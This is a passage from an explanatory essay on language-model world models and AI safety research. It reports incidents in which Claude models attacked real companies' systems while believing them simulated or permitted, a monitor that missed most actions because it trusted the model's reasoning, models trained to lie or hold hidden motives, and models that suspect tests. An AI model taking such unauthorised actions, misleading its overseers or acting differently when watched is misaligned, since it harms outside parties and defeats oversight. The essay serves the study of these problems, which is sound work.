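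Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack because the company's name was nearly the same as the fictional one's. Adding a record showing that the business was several years old barely changed how often the model kept interacting with the company's site. A notice that access wasn't permitted reduced the rate from 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

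### How would each side explain the incidents?

People who think language models have world models can point to the research model, which acted differently depending on whether its written reasoning described the internet as real. Othello-GPT similarly predicted different moves when researchers edited its activations to change a disc. The research model's reasoning was edited instead of its activations, but its behaviour still changed in the way the content would predict. On this reading, the model had a false picture of its situation and acted on it. Those who fear loss of control would add that Mythos 5 kept finding ways around obstacles over some 1,900 actions, which looks a lot like planning.

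A sceptic could say that "this is a simulation" is just what tends to come next in a transcript of a hacking exercise. Mythos 5's answers were inconsistent, and it was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when the researchers described a question as private. Reminding it which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came right before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. It seems to have been continuing a pattern at least as much as acting on a settled belief. The sceptic would also blame the people who configured the test.

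I don't think the evidence all supports one side, and it would be strange if a single state called "the model's belief" explained everything Mythos 5 did.

The sceptic's account of the incident doesn't easily explain how the plan stayed coherent through hours of failed attempts. The world-model account, though, fits poorly with the reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real and carried on anyway. In those reruns, its actions weren't guided simply by what it wrote about its surroundings.

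Anthropic also looked at the activations. For 44 of the 234 actions for which Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, a tool for describing activations translated some of them as "this is real". That could mean the network represented its situation more accurately than its text did. But the tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence.

The incidents also count against both of the original arguments. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. So a system can break into other people's computers without any aims of its own, which weakens the sceptics' third premise. But the incidents don't show a world model producing a wish for power either.

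### Is a wrong model worse than none?

For a weak system, it can be, as in the shop and household tests. But the agents in those tests mostly failed at their tasks. Mythos 5 was dangerous because it had so much correct information, including how PyPI works and how to get an email account, but was wrong about whether any of it was real. A program with no usable information about these things couldn't have published the package.

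The mistake may have come from training. Many of the environments in which Claude models train are simulations, so Anthropic suggests that the models may lean towards thinking they are in one whenever they are uncertain. That guess was nearly always right in training, but it was wrong and harmful outside it. The frog that snaps at a bead makes the same kind of mistake.

A model's false picture of its situation can also mislead whoever is monitoring it. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews other models' actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the claim in the written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half.

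Correcting the picture wouldn't always have been enough, though. Opus 4.7 was right that the company was real but attacked it anyway, because it was wrong about what it was allowed to do. So whether a model of the world makes a system safer depends on which facts the model represents correctly and how the system uses them.

### Do beliefs about understanding and danger go together?

If the two arguments had persuaded most experts, those who think language models understand language should also be the ones who fear catastrophe. The best test of this, now rather old, is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of people who study how computers process language. Its results are based on 327 researchers who had published recently. Of these, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 36% thought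 it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

The two beliefs were not closely linked. The pair isn't among the 20 strongest correlations that Michael and colleagues list between questions on different topics. The weakest of those is 0.28, so the correlation between these two beliefs can't have been much stronger. Believing that text-only models could understand correlated more strongly, at 0.42, with believing that recent progress was leading towards human-level AI.

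Among women, 37% said that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 58% of men, but 46% found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 36% of respondents overall. Michael and colleagues also looked for groups of opinions that tended to occur together, and one group included both belief in catastrophe and the view that much of the field's research was dubious or on the wrong track. Marcus's combination of views is therefore less unusual than it might seem. The phrase "decisions made by AI" in the catastrophe question could also cover a stupid mistake by a system with no understanding.

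ChatGPT came out a few months after that survey, so opinions may have changed a lot. Field's survey of 111 experts, published in 2025, found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The other group expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

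This suggests that beliefs about goals go with beliefs about danger, as the missing premises would lead us to expect. But Field didn't ask whether current models understand anything. One respondent wrote that language models have a broad understanding but no motivations or objectives, which is roughly Ng's position in the table. Another complained that people wrongly assume warnings about catastrophe are only about language models. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the clusters may not represent experts in general.

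Field also found that the least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, and suggested that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. That may be true, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, which could explain the same pattern.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, with more than 4,000 respondents. Only 3% named existential risk as a concern, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, although a larger group worried about controlling future AI or aligning it with human aims. Most of the concern was about who uses today's systems and what harm follows, which is largely the focus Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend.

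Other surveys seem to show far more alarm, partly because they ask a different question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%. Somebody who puts the chance at 5% might still name misinformation when asked what worries them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought the questions assumed the point of view of people who fear extinction.

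Estimates of existential risk from AI also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median estimate of 70% among 89 attendees after a March 2026 Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The audience had chosen to come, and its average estimate was already about 50% beforehand. None of these figures shows whether the people who fear catastrophe are the ones who think language models understand the world.

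Sceptics sometimes suggest that talking about AI as if it had a mind makes people afraid of it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such language on 815 people in the United States. One group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and another read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Two more groups read corresponding texts about the systems that recommend films and products.

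The wording made little difference. The combined results favoured no effect on fear of losing control of AI, though the results for language models alone were inconclusive. A fifth group read articles warning of catastrophe and then had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and of safety testing. But even those articles didn't clearly change the fear of losing control, so a single reading session may be too short to show what shapes it.

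## What do the rival views imply for making AI systems safe?

People who think a language model contains a detailed picture of the world have good reason to try to read that picture. Those who doubt it may prefer to build a separate model that people can inspect, or to test the language model's behavior without looking inside it. Researchers are pursuing all three approaches.

### The guarded diamond

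In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate, so an AI system runs it. A trained model takes recent pictures from the vault's camera and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

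Suppose an AI searches for plans to protect a diamond, and people rate each plan by the camera footage that a model predicts it will produce. A plan that stops a thief would get a high rating, but so would one that leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal or feeds the camera a false picture. More cameras would help, though a powerful search might find a plan that gets around them all. But to predict what a tampered camera will show, the model presumably needs some internal record of the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge".

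The obvious method is to train an extra part of the network, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal states. People can supply correct answers only for simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and two very different reporters would get all of those cases right. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's states into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator checks which point has the diamond. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would think. The two disagree only when a plan fools people, which is when the answer matters. If the people labelling the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator does better in training because it copies those mistakes.

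The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's, which assumes that the AI has one. A predictor that relied only on regularities in camera pictures might have no state for "fake diamond", leaving nothing to translate. Christiano and colleagues work with an imaginary predictor that has a tidy network of probabilities, but they expect real predictors to mix in heuristics and use different models for different situations. They think this would, if anything, make honest reporting harder.

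### Looking for truth in the activations

A simpler idea is to look for a state that marks statements as true or false. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that seemed to find one. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for the language model LLaMA 30b in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They trained the probes on statements about six subjects, such as animals and inventions, and tested them on scientific facts, where they were right 81% to 83% of the time. But on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the probes were right only 37% to 41% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated statements to 53% to 60%.

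A probe that detected only whether words belong together would tend to classify both "The Earth orbits the sun" and "The Earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true, because "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together with or without "doesn't". It would be detecting surface statistics, even if the model itself represented the truth somewhere else.

To make the target clearer, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four standards for calling an internal state belief-like:

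- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "The dog is to the left of the cup", and the opposite reading from its own negation.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading works across subjects, for cities as well as numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state in producing its answers. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use.

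All four are matters of degree, and none is enough alone. A state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be accurate on uncontroversial facts and perfectly coherent, but it wouldn't be the model's own view of what is true.

The failure on negations now looks less general. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on every layer of four small models. In a 32-layer model, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified negated sentences almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10, but probes in the middle layers handled both kinds. The choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier result, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed late layers, though they used an older model and more complicated probes. Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions are reliable mainly when the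 model only has to recall facts. They become unreliable when it has to compute and store intermediate results, as in checking that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany.

### What if the knowledge is scattered?

If a model tracks truth in one way for cities and in another for numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein would say that it has beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. This would be a serious problem for safety, because researchers would need a separate probe for each subject. They can train a probe only on cases where they already know the answers, so they couldn't train one on thefts that fool every camera.

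A model can process information with many separate rules and still produce a unified record. Othello-GPT works out the board with many local rules, yet simple probes can read the whole board. A language model's heuristics might similarly contribute to a shared record of what is true.

The evidence for such a record is mixed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with predictions made from the wording alone. Probes trained on statements about which number is larger or smaller were 97% accurate on Spanish-English translations, while predictions from wording were 49% accurate. This result is impressive because arithmetic and Spanish have little in common. But when researchers trained a probe only on "larger than" statements and tested it on "smaller than" statements, it was right 7% of the time for a model with 13 billion weights and 55% for one with 70 billion. The smaller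 model's probe had probably learned something like "the bigger number comes first", which makes a "larger than" statement true but a "smaller than" statement false.

The different locations may also follow a pattern. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds separate directions for different categories of fact, but their arrangement is similar in all fourteen of the small models it compares. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that researchers' method could still be uniform, even with the states in different places, if they had a theory of where to look for each kind of belief.

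### Can anyone detect a lie?

Even a good truth probe detects what the model represents as true, which may be false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models, for example by training them on invented documents. Standard probes then classified many of the false facts as true and their correct counterparts as false. Adversarial probes, designed to expose the implanted facts, could still distinguish most of them from truths, so the models didn't represent the false facts exactly as they did their other knowledge.

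Detecting lies is harder, because a lie requires both a false statement and a contrary belief. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to say the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned the answer as a reflex, and neither would be a lie. They found little evidence that the models in many earlier tests held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

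Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One assumed that every user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Detectors that didn't read the written reasoning were typically 81% to 85% accurate on lies that researchers had requested in a prompt, but only 50% to 65% accurate on the models trained to lie, where chance is 50%. An AI judge that read the reasoning scored 82%, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

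That choice was hard to avoid, because to show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers already need some way of detecting the lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors might be useful alongside other tools but can't support a confident claim that a model has no hidden goal. Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception, since Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. For example, an agent that had deleted a customer's files could say that it had run the usual clean-up.

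A newer method doesn't look for truth in particular. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. If h is the original list of activations, V the copy that describes and R the copy that rebuilds, training reduces the average of

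‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The descriptions preserve enough information to recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt the activations from the edited description and pushed the model in the corresponding direction. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

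This suits scattered knowledge better than a truth probe does, because a description can mention whatever is there. The training also rewards descriptions for preserving information instead of for pleasing people, so there is less pressure towards a human simulator. But the formula doesn't require descriptions to be true, and some contain invented details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated investigator had to find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. The investigator succeeded less than 3% of the time without this tool and still only 12% to 15% of the time with it.

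### Building the world model separately

Engineers could build an explicit world model and control what it is connected to, instead of searching a trained network for its knowledge. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI. It would produce theories to explain its observations and estimate the probabilities of answers to questions, but it would have no goals and take no actions. It could also act as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a simple rule would block the action if the probability was too high.

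The "guaranteed safe AI" programme, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, has a more ambitious goal. It requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that an AI system meets the specification. The proof might establish that

P_M(harm | π) ≤ ε

where M is the world model, π is the system's policy and ε is a very small number. However, this is a proof about M, and M may be wrong. Suppose that at each step the model misjudges the probability of any set of outcomes by at most δ. Over T steps, the true probability of harm could then be as high as ε + Tδ. If δ is one in a thousand, a plan with 100 steps could be ten percentage points riskier than the proof says, and for a plan with 1,000 steps the proof guarantees nothing.

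Yann LeCun's "objective-driven" design makes the world model a separate part of a machine that acts. The model predicts the results of possible actions, other parts give each prediction a score called a cost, and the machine picks the action with the lowest cost. Some costs would be fixed guardrails, such as a large penalty for a household robot that moves a knife near a person. LeCun thinks this would be safer than a language model, because the machine would check every action against the guardrails.

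The SmartVault has almost the same design, with a predictor, a score and a search. LeCun's guardrail works only if the robot's model correctly represents where people are. Searching makes errors in the model more dangerous, because a plan that the model wrongly predicts to be harmless can score better than one that really is harmless. Bengio's system wouldn't search for actions itself, but people could use its predictions to do so. Its hypotheses are supposed to include hidden causes, such as "someone tampered with the camera". This would solve much of the problem if the hypotheses are in terms people understand.

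All three designs depend on engineers being able to get enough knowledge of the world into one explicit model. Sense-plan-act rested on a similar assumption, although the models in these designs would mostly be learned. The designs don't depend on whether today's language models already have world models, and people who think they lack them have more reason to build one.

Brooks's objection that models go out of date still applies. A verifier might approve a robot's route through a kitchen, and then someone moves a chair. One answer is to use a cautious model that includes every possibility that can't be ruled out. This might work for railway signals, but in a busy kitchen, a verifier with a cautious enough model would reject nearly every plan. Richens and colleagues add that agents without an explicit world model may improve faster than people can learn accurate models of the agents' environments.

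Their theorem suggests solving this by extracting the world model from the agent. The extracted model would be most accurate for agents that are good at long tasks, and they expect problems such as reward hacking (scoring well without doing what people wanted) to matter most in those agents. The theorem is also a partial answer to Brooks, because no agent can be reliably good at long tasks in an environment that is too unpredictable to model.

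However, an agent can do a lot of harm without meeting the theorem's standard of competence, and little follows from the theorem about rare events, which include most catastrophes. The method also depends on the agent trying to succeed, since an agent that deliberately chose badly when questioned would give a false model. Finally, the method starts from a list of the possible states of the world, so someone would already have to define the state in which the diamond is safe.

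### Judging systems by what they do

Brooks tested each complete robot in a real building before adding another layer. Developers can likewise test a whole AI agent on real tasks and let it do more only after it has done well. They can also restrict its access, for instance by letting it read customer records but not delete them. The main argument for this approach, which Cooney and colleagues mention, is that people ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever a model believes. People who disagree about what is inside a language model can still agree on whether it passed a test.

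Behaviour can even be evidence of something like belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. One area was whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and another was a party game in which players try to identify a hidden werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number z for each case, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula was

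log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b log(z/(1 − z))

where p is the probability that the model says yes, and a and b depend on the question. For the most capable models, this predicted most answers well, even in an area that Smolin and Wilder hadn't used to fit the formula. It worked much less well for weaker models.

This matters if knowledge is scattered, because a model could combine many heuristics and still behave as if it had one coherent belief. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that all the main ways of measuring a language model's confidence, including asking it, are unreliable. Smolin and Wilder, however, found that the probabilities capable models state are fairly good measures of the inferred belief. But if a model consistently hid what it knew, its answers would also be consistent, and we would infer the wrong belief from them.

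The main weakness of behavioural testing is that the future may not resemble the tests. The network trained on shortest routes through Manhattan would have passed a test of ordinary trips, but it usually failed after one forced detour. Even if conditions stay the same, when a system passes all n independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 perfect tests, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day for a system used a million times a day.

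A test can also differ from real use because the model detects that it is a test. In one safety test, Anthropic checked whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files. Descriptions of its activations showed signs that it suspected a test 16% of the time, although its output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% for standard coding problems and less than 1% for real conversations. These descriptions can be wrong, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fewer such signs when they made the tests more realistic, as expected if the signs were genuine. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use if the model might act differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

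Testing in real conditions reduces this problem, but a failure there can do real damage. A single bad action is also hard to interpret. Cooney and colleagues note that it might be a mistake unlikely to happen again, whereas evidence of a harmful goal would be a stronger reason to expect more harm. So even people who care only about behaviour have a reason to study what happens inside the model.

Limits on use don't require anyone to predict what a system will do. An agent with no way to delete records won't delete them, whatever it represents. But limits can fail. The Claude models that broke into real companies had internet access only because of a configuration error. Limits also make a system less useful, so developers are under pressure to relax them. Each time they do, the system can do things nobody has seen it do before.
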